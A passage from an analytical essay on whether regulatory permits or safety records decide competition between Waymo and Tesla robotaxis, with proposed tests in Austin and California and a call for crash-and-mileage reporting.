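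Alphabet's money also helped Waymo, which spent 11 years developing its cars before it opened a driverless service to the public. Few start-ups could have waited that long. But a wealthy owner does not guarantee success, since GM spent more than $10 billion on Cruise.

Even if permits did decide the outcome, a similar system would be hard to apply to most AI products. A taxi has to be in San Francisco to pick up a passenger there, and the police can stop it. A company can offer a language model there from another country, or publish its weights, and an order like the one against Fable 5 would then do little to stop people from using it. Even for taxis, a company that fails to satisfy one state can start in another. Tesla chose Texas, which requires much less of driverless companies than California does.

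Tesla may still win. If its cameras turn out to be as safe as Waymo's sensors, Waymo will have paid for equipment it didn't need, and will have to remove it or charge more than Tesla. The cheaper car would be just as safe, so this wouldn't show that safety measures must cost almost nothing to survive competition. That claim would gain real support only if Tesla's cars proved more dangerous and still took Waymo's customers.

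Austin is the best place to look for that, because both companies operate there and no permit requirement keeps Tesla out. Suppose Tesla charges $3 less for the same ride, has enough cars, and crashes more often. If most passengers switch to Tesla, Waymo's position in California depends on its permits. If most stay with Waymo, the reason could be its safety or its shorter waits and smoother driving. A well-publicised accident could help to separate these explanations, because it would change what passengers believe about safety without changing fares or waiting times.

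A California permit for Tesla would provide another test of whether Waymo keeps its customers there because of the permits or because of its driving. If Waymo then lost customers to a cheaper and more dangerous service, the permits had been protecting it, and safety alone was not enough to compete. If Waymo kept its customers despite charging higher fares, its driving mattered more than the permits.

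Researchers can't run either test properly with the data they have. Companies must report their crashes to NHTSA but not how many miles they drive, and IIHS found that only Waymo volunteered enough information to calculate a crash rate. IIHS wants a national system that collects both crashes and miles. Reporting miles would cost the companies almost nothing, because their cars already record every mile.
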